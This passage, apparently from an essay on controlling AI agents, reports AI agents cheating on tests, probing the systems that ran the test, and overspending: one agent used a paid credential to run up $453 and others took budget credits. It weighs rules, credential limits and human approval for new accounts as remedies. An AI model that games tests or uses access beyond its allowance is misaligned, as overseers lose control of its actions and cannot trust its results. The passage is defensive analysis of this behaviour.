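**A clear rule** takes almost no effort to add. In the Gemini follow-up, a general reminder of the policy reduced the cases from 13 in 18 runs to 4, and so did a specific rule in the instructions. These numbers are small, and the two models responded differently. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 7 cases in 9 runs to none, while Gemini 3 Flash only went from 6 to 4.

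A larger test gave a similar result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested increasingly strict instructions on 22 models doing 23 security exercises. The strictest version, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more with the stricter instructions, and some of the cheating moved from looking up answers to probing the systems that ran the test. Because the list and the threat came together, we can't tell whether the threat had any effect of its own.

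A rule can also cover only what its author thinks of. A direct prohibition reduced gaming to almost nothing in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' sales task, where the researchers knew which trick to forbid. The Codex user, who didn't know this beforehand, has since forbidden all paid external calls and instructed the agent to save its work and stop when it reaches a limit. This is a better rule because it covers what to do as well as what to avoid.

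**Limits on credentials** work regardless of what the agent wants or how it reads its instructions. Without a credential for the paid route, the session could not have run up the $453. In the Gemini follow-up, 9 of the 12 cases that remained after the three remedies came from the budget task, where the agent still had a working tool for taking the credits. Removing that tool would have prevented those 9 cases, whichever model was running.

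The remedy has a drawback, since an agent without credentials can't do work that needs them. The company can lessen this drawback by giving the agent its own credentials, each with a small budget, and keeping the live product's credentials somewhere else. The Codex user recommends much the same. Separate credentials also make it clear who spent what, which the user couldn't work out for the second provider.

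I would address credentials first, then give agents an accepted way to report being blocked, and loosen the cap last, unless it is plainly too low for a job with a definite end.

Even then, the company can withhold only the credentials it knows about. A self-modifying agent that can open accounts can get new credentials, so the gateway should always require a person's approval to open an account, however much of the action budget is left.
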